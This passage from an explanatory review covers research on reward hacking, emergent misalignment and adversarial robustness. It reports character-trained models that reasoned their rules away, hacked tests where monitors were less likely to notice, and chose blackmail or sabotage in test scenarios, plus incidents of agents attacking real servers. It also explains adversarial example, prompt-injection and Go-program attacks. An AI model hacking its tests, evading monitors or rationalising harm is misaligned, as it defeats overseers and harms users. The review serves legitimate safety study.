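The character-trained models could still recall their rules, but before 92% of their harmful answers they reasoned that the rules did not apply, for instance because a home-made blade was only a small weapon. The original model did this before 34% of its harmful answers. Putting the constitution back in the prompt reduced the harmful answers, but most of the effect remained. Optimisation pressure seems to have changed how these models interpreted their rules more than whether they could recall them.

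Character training also changed which hacks the models committed. Khursheed and colleagues had three other language models review the coding transcripts for misconduct. On the larger software tasks, all three caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' hacks. The gap mostly disappeared on tasks that every model had hacked, which suggests the character-trained models hacked more often where cheating was hard to spot. Training pressure can also make a model's visible reasoning less reliable for catching errors.

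### Stated beliefs and later training

The harm from exploitable tests may spread beyond coding. Earlier research found that models that learn to hack their tests can develop *emergent misalignment*, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads a model to behave badly in unrelated situations. It also found a remedy, *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack, but the misbehaviour spreads much less, perhaps because hacking no longer implies that the model is generally badly behaved.

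In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to build the same protection into a model in advance. They trained the open model Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses in their tests. The model appeared to accept this idea. It defended reward hacking in debates, applied the idea to related questions and judged its own hacks more favourably.

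Jose and Stastny then trained the model on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about possible hacks. By the end, the models that learned to hack did so nearly every time. They scored the models for misconduct such as blackmail, deceiving users and framing a colleague, with higher scores for worse behaviour. Five runs without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36, and four runs with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55. Inoculation prompts kept the scores of models without the documents close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

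The documents therefore changed what the model said about hacking, but they did not provide the protection that a sentence or two in the training prompt did. They also made the model learn to hack sooner and raised its score on one of the misconduct tests before any hacking began.

Documents can sometimes change the effects of later training. In a control experiment, Jose and Stastny used about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. Once the model had learned to hack, it gave more consequentialist answers to ethical questions. Learning to hack had no such effect without the documents, and the documents alone had little effect. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association more easily than break an old one, such as the link between cheating and general bad character that a model probably acquires from ordinary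 text.

This conclusion is based on one model, one set of problems and much less text than a large developer might use. The two sets of documents also differed in ways other than whether the association was new. But the experiment is good evidence that asking a model about its values is a poor test of how those values will hold up in later training.

### Training that carries over to unlike situations

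In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results from Anthropic. They tested Claude models in fictional workplaces where the model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time on average.

Training the model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in very similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much of this data brought it down to about 1%. However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate, broader audit, so the test was no longer a good guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

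The most useful data looked quite different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. About 3 million tokens of this text improved the test result as much as the largest set of test-like examples, which was roughly 28 times larger. The resulting model also did best in the broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Kutasov and colleagues left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the model made unethical choices 19% of the time.

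Anthropic's released models showed a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods, including documents about the constitution and stories of AI systems behaving well. In a separate experiment, training on a large set of such texts reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although they were not written for the blackmail test.

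Kutasov and colleagues also found that these gains lasted through further reinforcement learning. This does not conflict with the results for gpt-oss-20b, because the further training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the constitution also encouraged. Khursheed and colleagues offer the same explanation for why the effects of character training lasted in earlier studies. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not expect their methods to reduce the risk of reward hacking in environments that encourage it.

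The two groups' results differ on whether reasons matter. Kutasov and colleagues got much better results from examples that explained why an action was right, whereas the three constitutions given to gpt-oss-20b did about equally well whatever reasons they contained. The choice of reasons may explain some of this difference. The reason for honesty in the value-grounded constitution is that it helps Americans beat their foreign competitors, which is an unusual argument for honesty.

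Later findings from Anthropic are also mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten measurable problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in audits with long conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Anthropic notes that nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success of the ethical-advice data is therefore probably not typical of alignment training.

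### Small open models and frontier models

The experiments that rewarded exploits all used open models much smaller than the leading ones.

| Study | Models | Did the researchers reward exploits? |
|---|---|---|
| Çağatan and Zhao | Qwen2.5, 1.5 to 14 billion parameters | Yes |
| Khursheed and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Yes |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Yes |
| Gui | Eight recent coding models and Claude Opus 4.8 | No, he only observed finished models |
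| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 and smaller Claude models | No, they rewarded good behaviour |

In the small-model studies, the researchers controlled the reward and could compare each model before and after training, so they can say with some confidence that the training caused the change. In frontier models, Gui observed the behaviour but could not identify its cause. Kutasov and colleagues found that their training worked in frontier models, but did not test it against a conflicting reward. None of these studies thoroughly taught a frontier model a character and then rewarded the model for cheating.

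Some recent incidents look like the result of such a conflict. Khursheed and colleagues mention OpenAI agents that attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face despite noting in their reasoning that this was out of bounds. They also mention a Claude model that kept attacking real targets after arguing that they were simulated. That argument resembles the excuses given by their own character-trained models. They suggest that rewards for breaking rules may have contributed to such incidents but have no direct evidence.

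It is hard to tell how well the small-model results apply to frontier training. Khursheed and colleagues made every coding task exploitable and trained only a small set of added parameters. A large developer can fix many of its tests and teach a constitution far more thoroughly. But frontier training lasts much longer than 50 steps, and a more capable model can find exploits that its developers have missed.

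## Average performance and deliberately searched-for failures

A system that fails on one input in a million performs very well on average. A test on 10,000 random inputs would miss the failure 99% of the time, and ordinary users might rarely encounter it. But an attacker, a tester or even an agent's own planner may search for the failing input, and needs to find it only once to be able to use it repeatedly.

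The gap between random and searched-for failures can be very large even in a simple system. Take a scoring rule with 10,000 inputs, such as the brightness of each pixel in a small image. The rule multiplies each input by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Suppose each input can change by 0.05, too little for a person to notice. Each change then moves the output up or down by 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

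If the signs of the changes are random, most of the changes cancel out. A sum of n random steps of equal size typically grows with √n, so the output moves by about 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05. An attacker who knows the sign of every weight can make all the changes push the output the same way, moving it by 0.0005 × 10,000 = 5. The chosen changes are no larger than the random ones, but their effect is 100 times as large. This ratio is the square root of the number of inputs, so with a million inputs it would be 1,000.

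Random testing would almost never find the worst case, because the chance of guessing all 10,000 signs correctly is one in 2^10,000. But an attacker who gets only 60% of the signs right still moves the output by 1, which is twenty times the typical random effect. An attack designed for one model may therefore work on another whose weights are only roughly similar.

### Adversarial examples and their causes

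An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would still get it right. Most of the research concerns images. Attackers usually calculate how the model's error depends on each pixel, shift every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error, trim any change that exceeds the permitted size, and repeat. Developers train models in much the same way, except that they adjust the weights instead of the pixels, and do so to reduce the error.

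Real networks are not linear, and researchers disagree about why they are so vulnerable. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) trace many adversarial examples to patterns that help a model classify images. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the right label, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted change to the image. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use any useful feature, robust or not. A texture too faint for people to see might identify cats as well as ears do, and an attacker can reverse the texture without changing the ears.

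To test this, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a random new label and changed the image slightly, so that an existing classifier assigned it that label. To a person, the result might look like a picture of a dog wrongly labelled "cat". They then trained a new classifier on these images alone. It correctly classified 63.3% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, where guessing would score 10%. A classifier trained on the original images scored 95.3%. The invisible changes must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

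The changes might also have strengthened some visible features a little. In a stricter version, the new label depended on the original class, so that, for example, every dog was relabelled as a cat. Relying on the visible features would then give wrong answers on the test, but the new classifier still scored 43.7%.

This account also explains why an attack on one model often works on another, since models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same brittle features. But it does not cover every case. Ilyas and colleagues mention adversarial examples that another researcher built without using such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in the weights of one particular model.

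Another explanation concerns how networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has units if features share units, which is called *superposition*. Activating one feature then slightly activates others. This rarely matters on ordinary inputs because few features are active at once. However, an attacker can activate many unrelated features very slightly, so that their side effects on one target add up, as the pixel changes did in the linear example.

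Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, using small networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 units. When features were rarer in the data, the networks packed in more of them and generally became more vulnerable. The main exception was a dip in vulnerability when features shared units in opposite pairs. *Adversarial training*, or training a model on attacked inputs, made the networks pack in fewer features. In a real image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could only test whether adversarial training reduced superposition, which they had to measure indirectly.

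In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that attacks transferred between small networks 5% of the time when the networks arranged their features differently, and 98% of the time when the arrangements were nearly the same. They also derived a formula for the best attack. The attacks they found by search closely matched those given by the formula, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match.

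*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cautions that this close match with the formula does not by itself establish superposition as the source of the weakness. The formula gives the best attack on any linear network of this kind, including one with no superposition. The transfer results are more informative because they depend on how the features share units. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but is not the only possible cause. Their conclusion is also compatible with the brittle-features explanation, since a network could store brittle features in shared units.

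### A weak player that beats superhuman Go programs

Programs that play the board game Go ought to be harder to exploit than image classifiers, because they learn by playing against an opponent and look ahead before each move. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo trains by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. With 4,096 *visits*, a measure of how much it searches before each move, KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

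Wang and colleagues trained an adversary to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary's network began with random weights and learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not inspect that network's weights, and in the game it could only make legal moves. It would have learned little from losing every game, so it started against older versions of KataGo that did not search and faced stronger ones as it improved.

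The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search, and was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules KataGo was set to use. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from doing this, and repeated the attack.

The second adversary exploited a different weakness by setting up positions in which KataGo let it capture a large group of stones that formed a ring. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this *cyclic attack* won 97.3% of games against the ordinary KataGo at 4,096 visits and 95.7% against the version with the passing rule. It still won 72% when KataGo used 10 million visits. Training this adversary took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but this was still a large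 amount because KataGo had trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on one graphics processor.

KataGo beats professional Go players but loses to an adversarial program that amateurs can beat. The adversary therefore wins by exploiting a weakness in KataGo, not by playing better Go. Self-play had not removed this weakness, presumably because KataGo never met an opponent that tried to exploit it.

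The adversary won only a small share of games against programs it had not trained on, but human experts learned its strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs consistently, without help from a computer.

### Three attempts to defend KataGo

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025), several of the same researchers tested three defences against the cyclic attack by training new adversaries against each one. All three defences failed, even though the attack is simple enough to explain to a beginner and so looks easy to fix.

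KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun the first defence. From December 2022, KataGo started 0.08% of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from positions typical of the cyclic attack. The defended program never lost to the original adversary. But when Tseng and colleagues trained that adversary further against the defended program, its win rate rose from 0% to 92%. This extra training took 8% as much compute as the defence.

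They also found a new weakness, the *gift attack*. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The adversary uses this to rescue a group of stones that had seemed lost. Wu added examples of the gift attack and of a newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training, but another adversary then beat the updated program with a larger ring.

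For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest adversary and then training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo soon learned to win more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, at 256 visits. The final version also beat all the earlier adversaries, but not new ones. One new adversary learned another cyclic attack with less than 5% of the defended program's training computation. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence did make attacks harder.

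For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues changed the type of network. KataGo and similar programs used convolutional networks, which combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board and so might fail to recognise a large ring as one group. The new program used a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players but had the same weakness.

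| Defence | New attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Training on attack positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on attack positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds against adversaries | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

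More search usually helps the defender. FAR.AI's *Beyond the Board* reports that the cyclic attack that won 65% of games against the December 2023 network won only 27% when the network used 65,536 visits.

In the nine-round experiment, training KataGo to resist the attacks took one-eighteenth of the computation needed to find them, but each defence generalised poorly. The new rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, which makes little difference to a human player. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, Wu pointed out that even the attack on the transformer was a cyclic one. The programs seem to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea.

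Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the common cause, because a program then only faces an opponent with the same weaknesses. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, finding attacks more efficiently so a program can learn from many more of them, or updating the program while an attacker is still learning. They think a fully robust Go program may be possible.

KataGo has changed since these tests. *CheatBench* (2026), a test of cheating by AI agents, used version 1.18.2 as an opponent, and KataGo's developers have released transformer networks. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports in *Transformers are here* that these networks play significantly better and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to cyclic attacks, so better play alone is not evidence that the new networks resist them. The transformer that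 Tseng and colleagues trained was also vulnerable, which suggests that changing the architecture is not enough either.

### Whether scale helps

Larger models and more training data seem to make systems more robust, though often slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image models on altered pictures, including ones with geometric masks, visual noise or a change of artistic style. Ten times as much training data was associated with an attack success rate about 3 percentage points lower, and a model ten times as large with a rate about 13 points lower. If the trend for data held, cutting attack success from 30% to 15% would take over 50,000 times as much data.

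These two figures overlap, because the larger models also tended to have more training data. Data quality mattered too. The best model was trained on a carefully selected collection of images and slightly outperformed models trained on about 155 times as many. Most of the alterations did not come from searching for the particular model's failures, so the study is better evidence about unusual images than about determined attackers.

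Scale may also affect how much computation a defence needs. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reanalysed public data on adversarial training, using a method and decision rule registered in advance. The data covered eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. The models' main task was to recognise spam, and an automated search altered the text to make them misclassify it. Canale measured how much computation each model needed to keep the attack's success rate at or below 10% while losing no more than two percentage points of ordinary accuracy.

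The computation needed for defence grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters (95% interval for the exponent 0.42 to 0.78), so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much computation to defend. Pretraining computation grew in proportion to N, so the computation needed for defence fell from about 0.3% of pretraining computation for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. Three other tasks gave exponents between 0.35 and 0.49.

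The training recipe also changed with size, which probably lowers the estimate. The smallest model went through 60 rounds of defence and the largest only five, so the small models may have had more training than they needed. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same recipe, the exponent was 0.25, but the interval from −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to support a conclusion. When the training used a weaker attack, no model reached the 10% target.

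Canale makes no claim about current frontier models. The result covers one model family and one kind of attack, which the models faced in both training and testing. The Go programs became good at resisting the kind of attack they had trained on but then lost to new variants. The exponent measures the computation needed to reach a target against an attacker of fixed strength, but real attackers can also use more computation. The researchers who produced the original data found that, for a model of a given size, attackers gained more from extra computation than defenders did.

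### More computation at answer time

Developers can also let a model reason for longer before it answers. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with o1-preview and o1-mini, two early OpenAI reasoning models. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while ignoring a marked passage, where an attacker could write almost anything to cause a wrong answer. Many kinds of attack succeeded less often when the models reasoned for longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero. The models had received no training against these particular attacks.

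More reasoning helped most clearly when the rules were unambiguous. When the model had to apply a broad policy on harmful requests, attackers often found wordings that the policy did not clearly forbid answering, and more reasoning did not reliably help. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who may apply a clear law more reliably with more time to think but cannot remove its loopholes.

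More reasoning also did little against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, note that it cut the attack success rate only from 46% to 39% on a version of o1 that could process images. They propose that extra computation helps mainly when a model can already partly understand attacked inputs. If the attack has corrupted what the model perceives, the model will base its longer reasoning on false information.

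To test the idea, researchers compared three similar vision models with different amounts of adversarial training. They told each model to ignore the text in an image while an attacker tried to make the model produce that text. The instruction made the attack much harder against the most robust model, made little difference for the middle one, and if anything helped the attacker against the least robust.

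Another model, with 20 billion parameters, gained little from longer reasoning until McDonald and colleagues made its image processor more robust. In one example, the improved model correctly identified a weevil after mentioning the insect's characteristic snout 28 times in its reasoning. The original model mentioned the snout four times, concluded that it was absent and gave the wrong answer.

KataGo's results fit this pattern fairly well. Increasing its search about 2,400-fold, from 4,096 visits to 10 million, raised its win rate against the cyclic adversary only from about 3% to 28%. The search relies on the network's evaluation of each position, so it can miss a danger that the network consistently underestimates.

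### Easy questions and consistent answers

Current models also fail on easy questions when nobody is attacking them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. A family stayed in the exam only if at least three out of four people solved the original.

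The five most consistent models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also estimated how often a model would be correct on all 16 tries at a family of questions, with four tries at each of its four versions. By this measure, the same five models averaged 86%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

If a model had an independent 97% chance of being right on every try, it would get 16 in a row right only about 60% of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on certain questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six of its recorded tries, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking again or taking a vote could help only with the questions that it sometimes got right.

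Models that differ slightly in average accuracy can differ much more in consistency. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 6.6 percentage points below GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points below it on consistency. Refusals to answer harmless questions accounted for 4.4 of those 29.4 points.

Mistakes in visual perception caused about 73% of the wrong answers, and more reasoning helped much less with these than with mistakes on text tasks. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its consistency by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3 points on vision tasks. This resembles the results on attacked images, although nobody had tampered with these pictures.

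Models fail more often on this exam than on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong. This selection was a mild search for failures. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the leading models did, and nobody tested whether the same person would be right 16 times in a row.

Different models often failed on the same version of a question. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong at least once. The models failed that version in 78 of 108 tries, and failed the other three versions 11 times in total. A tester who searched all four versions would have found this weakness, but one who tried only one of the other three would probably have concluded that the models could do the task.

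## How efficient design gives up margins for unexpected conditions

A system can become fragile even if nobody searches for its weak points. Designers with a limited budget put protection where they expect trouble and leave little anywhere else. Carlson and Doyle built a theory on this observation in *Highly Optimized Tolerance*. The term describes systems that cope very well with the disturbances they were designed for but are extremely sensitive to design flaws and unplanned disturbances. Carlson and Doyle apply the idea to power grids, computer networks and living cells, and explain it with an imaginary forest.

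### A forest planted for expected fires

The forest is a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each of which is empty or holds a tree. A single spark lands somewhere on the grid. If it hits an empty cell, nothing burns. If it hits a tree, the fire spreads to any tree directly above, below or beside it, and continues until the whole connected cluster has burned. The yield is the share of cells that still hold trees afterwards, averaged over the places where the spark might land:

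yield = share of cells planted − average share of cells burned.

Suppose the trees are scattered at random. While the forest is sparse, the clusters are small and more trees mean a higher yield. On a large grid, once trees fill about 59% of the cells, they begin to join into one cluster that spans the forest. One spark can then burn much of the forest, and planting more trees lowers the yield.

A designer can do much better by choosing where the trees go. In one example, where sparks are most common near one corner, Carlson and Doyle started with an empty grid and added one tree at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. This simple procedure reached yields above 0.9 and produced compact blocks of trees separated by lines of empty cells, which act as firebreaks. The blocks were small where sparks were common and large where they were rare.

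Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derived the best block sizes for a large forest divided by firebreaks. Where sparks land with density p and blocks have size s, the expected fire damage per unit of area is p × s. The firebreaks take up land in proportion to 1/√s, because small blocks have more edge for their size. The combined loss from fires and firebreaks is lowest when s is proportional to p^(−2/3), so an area with one-eighth the spark density should have blocks four times as large.

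The largest blocks are therefore where the designer least expects a fire. Carlson and Doyle report that if sparks start to land evenly across a forest optimised for a concentrated pattern, large fires become more common than small ones. A layout error as small as a single tree in a firebreak also lets fire through to the next block.

A random forest has neither weakness. Its expected yield is the same wherever sparks tend to land, and one misplaced tree makes little difference. But its fires are much larger on average than those in the designed forest when sparks land in the expected pattern. Carlson and Doyle mention that engineers commonly accept a yield somewhat below the peak in return for more protection against flaws and surprises.

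### Two regions and a fixed budget

A smaller example shows where the sensitivity comes from. A disturbance hits region A with probability 0.9 and region B with probability 0.1. The loss in the region it hits is 1 divided by the protection there, and the designer has one unit of protection to divide. If A gets a share a, then

expected loss = 0.9/a + 0.1/(1 − a).

At the best split, moving a little protection from one region to the other does not change the expected loss. This requires 0.9/a² = 0.1/(1 − a)², so A gets three times as much protection as B (0.75 and 0.25). The expected loss is then 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6, compared with 2.0 for an even split.

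If the probabilities are reversed, the optimised design has an expected loss of 0.1/0.75 + 0.9/0.25 = 3.73, while the even split still loses 2.0. The even split gives B twice as much protection as the optimised design, which looks wasteful under the expected conditions. Optimisation removes any margin that the objective does not reward, and the objective here did not include the chance of a reversal.

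Small forecasting errors do not cause this damage, because the optimised design beats the even split as long as A takes more than 75% of the hits. The design is fragile only to large changes in the probabilities.

### Overfitting as a lost margin

Machine-learning models can lose their margins in a similar way when they *overfit*, or match their training data so closely that they do worse on new data. Suppose ten equally spaced measurements lie along a straight line, each with an independent random error of about one unit. A polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients can pass exactly through all ten points, so it fits them better than a fitted straight line, which will miss most of them.

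The polynomial's typical error is about 6 units halfway between the first two points and about 430 units one step beyond the last point, while the straight line's is less than 1 unit in both places. To match the random errors exactly, the polynomial has to swing widely everywhere else, and the training score doesn't penalise those swings.

A model can overfit while still improving on new data, if its training score improves faster. When its performance on new data falls while its training score keeps rising, overfitting is a case of the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising harder makes the outcome worse.

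Very large networks often fit their training data exactly without such wild swings, because many settings of their parameters fit the data and training tends to find a fairly smooth one. For the ten-coefficient polynomial, only one setting passes through all ten points. A perfect score on the proxy therefore doesn't always mean that the margin is gone.

### Rewarding the margin

If optimisation removes margins that the objective does not reward, designers can keep a margin by changing the objective. The table compares four ways to divide the protection between regions A and B.

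| What the designer minimises | Protection for A and B | Expected loss as planned | Expected loss if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.60 | 3.73 |
| Expected squared loss | 0.68 and 0.32 | 1.64 | 2.92 |
| Expected loss, with a 20% chance of reversal | 0.63 and 0.37 | 1.70 | 2.58 |
| Worst possible loss | 0.50 and 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Designing for the worst case gives a guarantee, but it performs worst of the options if the forecast is right. Allowing for a 20% chance of reversal adds only 0.10 to the loss under the planned conditions and reduces the loss after a reversal by more than 1.

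The second row is more surprising because the designer never considered a reversal. Squaring the loss makes large losses count for more, which shifts protection towards B, where a hit does the most damage. This extra protection also helps if B is hit more often than expected.

Newman and colleagues studied this kind of risk aversion in the forest by replacing the yield with a measure that penalises very large fires more heavily. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, the mean yield was 0.904 for the ordinary design, 0.900 for a risk-averse design and 0.888 for a more strongly risk-averse one. Both risk-averse designs made large fires much rarer and ruled out the loss of the whole forest. They expected these designs to cope better with gaps in firebreaks and changes in the sparks, because the largest blocks are smaller, but they did not test this. They also caution that risk aversion could reduce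 performance more in other models.

### Noise, dropout and flat minima

Developers can apply the same idea to neural networks by disturbing them during training. One method adds random noise to the network's parameters and trains it to do well on average despite the noise. If each parameter receives independent noise with a small variance σ², the average loss is approximately

loss without noise + (σ²/2) × total curvature.

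The total curvature is the sum, over all parameters, of how sharply the loss bends as each one changes. A *flat minimum* is a parameter setting with low loss and low curvature, so small changes to it do little harm. Suppose a sharp minimum has a loss of 0.10 and a total curvature of 100, while a flat one has a loss of 0.15 and a total curvature of 10. The sharp minimum is better without noise, but a noise variance of 0.002 raises its average loss to 0.20 and the flat one's to only 0.16.

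In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied the *evolution strategy*, a training method that creates many randomly altered copies of a network, tests each one and moves the parameters towards the better copies. It therefore maximises the average reward of the altered copies rather than the reward of the unaltered network. In one simple test, reward increased along a path that became steadily narrower. An ordinary gradient method followed the path to the end, but the evolution strategy with large alterations stopped early because too many of the copies would have fallen off the path further along.

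They also trained networks with about 167,000 parameters to make a simulated humanoid walk. The networks trained by the evolution strategy withstood random changes to their parameters much better than equally good walkers trained by two other methods. One of these, a genetic algorithm, also altered networks at random but did not score them by the average reward of their altered copies. Random changes during the search were therefore not enough to produce the same robustness.

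Averaging reward over altered copies of a setting can favour a setting that earns nothing itself. In another test, Lehman and colleagues surrounded a small area of zero reward with a ring of high reward. When the alterations were large, the evolution strategy settled in the zero-reward area because most of the altered copies landed on the ring.

At each training step, *dropout* switches off each of a network's units with a fixed probability, often one half, and scales up the others to compensate. Suppose ten units carry the same signal, and the network adds them up with weights that total 1. If all the weight is on one unit, the output under dropout is either zero or twice the right value, and the average squared error is 1. If the weight is spread evenly, the average squared error is 0.1. Without dropout, both arrangements have the same training loss, so the loss does not favour the one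 with spare capacity. Such capacity may also have other sources, since researchers have observed backup behaviour in language models.

These methods protect mainly against disturbances like those used in training. A network that tolerates missing units may still fail on an altered image, and training with random noise on the inputs may not protect against a deliberate attack. How flat a minimum is also depends on the kind of weight change used to measure it. In many common networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged but alters the curvature.

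### Survival of the flattest

Genomes change at random when organisms copy them, so evolution can favour tolerance to such changes. *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001) tested this with small computer programs that copy themselves, sometimes with mistakes, and compete for limited resources. The researchers started with 40 different ancestors and evolved two populations from each under identical conditions, except that one population had four times the mutation rate of the other.

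Wilke and Adami (2003) report in *Evolution of mutational robustness* that after 1,000 generations, programs in the populations with the lower mutation rate tended to copy themselves faster. In 12 of the 40 pairs of populations, the dominant program from the low-mutation population was more than 1.5 times as fast as the one from the high-mutation population, and in two of these, more than ten times as fast.

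The researchers then had the two programs in each of the 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. The faster program won at low rates, but in every pair the slower one won once the rate was high enough. The slower programs were more robust to mutation, so more of their mutated copies still worked well. Biologists call this *survival of the flattest*, because the winner occupies a lower but flatter peak when fitness is plotted against genotype.

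Wilke and Adami explain the result with a simple model in which every mutation is either harmless or fatal. A strain's growth rate is then its copying speed times the share of its offspring that survive. For example, suppose strain A has a copying speed of 1.1 and a surviving share of e^(−0.4μ), where μ is the mutation rate, while strain B has a copying speed of 1 and a surviving share of e^(−0.2μ). The two grow equally fast when 1.1 × e^(−0.4μ) = e^(−0.2μ), which gives μ = ln(1.1)/0.2, or about 0.48. Strain A grows faster than B at mutation rates below this and slower at rates above it.

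Many mutations do only some harm, and *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models this case with smooth, bell-shaped fitness peaks and normally distributed mutations. A wide peak can have a large advantage when mutations affect many traits at once. With ten traits and a mutation variance of 1 in each, a population's average fitness is only 3% of the peak's height on a peak with a squared width of 2, but 24% on a peak with a squared width of 12. Selection therefore favours the wider peak unless the narrow one is more than about 7.6 times as high.

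The digital experiment is strong evidence that selection can favour robustness over speed, but it doesn't show how often the two conflict. The researchers ran contests only for the pairs with a large difference in speed, and the other 28 pairs had smaller differences or none in that direction. Wilke and Adami did not understand well what made the slower programs robust, but they suggest that it can involve adding redundancy and losing some highly optimised functions. When they wrote, virologists had not yet found clear experimental evidence of the same effect in viruses.

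### Whether engineered, evolved and learned systems differ in kind

Alderson and Doyle argue that the structure of highly organised systems comes from the demands placed on them and depends little on whether design or evolution produced it. *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* (Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, 2002) supports this with a population of small forests that evolved by random mutation and selection. The survivors developed blocks and firebreaks much like those in deliberately designed forests. Without sparks, the forests would eventually have filled with trees and had no firebreaks.

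Zhou and colleagues also compared two ways of selecting the survivors. They judged the "tortoises" by their average yield over every possible spark, and the "hares" by their yield after one random spark per generation. Sparks were common in one corner of the grid and rare in the opposite one. The hares gradually lost the firebreaks in the rarely hit area, which made room for more trees, and they usually outcompeted the tortoises. But when a spark landed there, it burned so many trees that almost all the hares died out. The hares avoided extinction only because the simulation always kept the best 50 of each type. The tortoises then spread, until the hares recovered and overtook them again.

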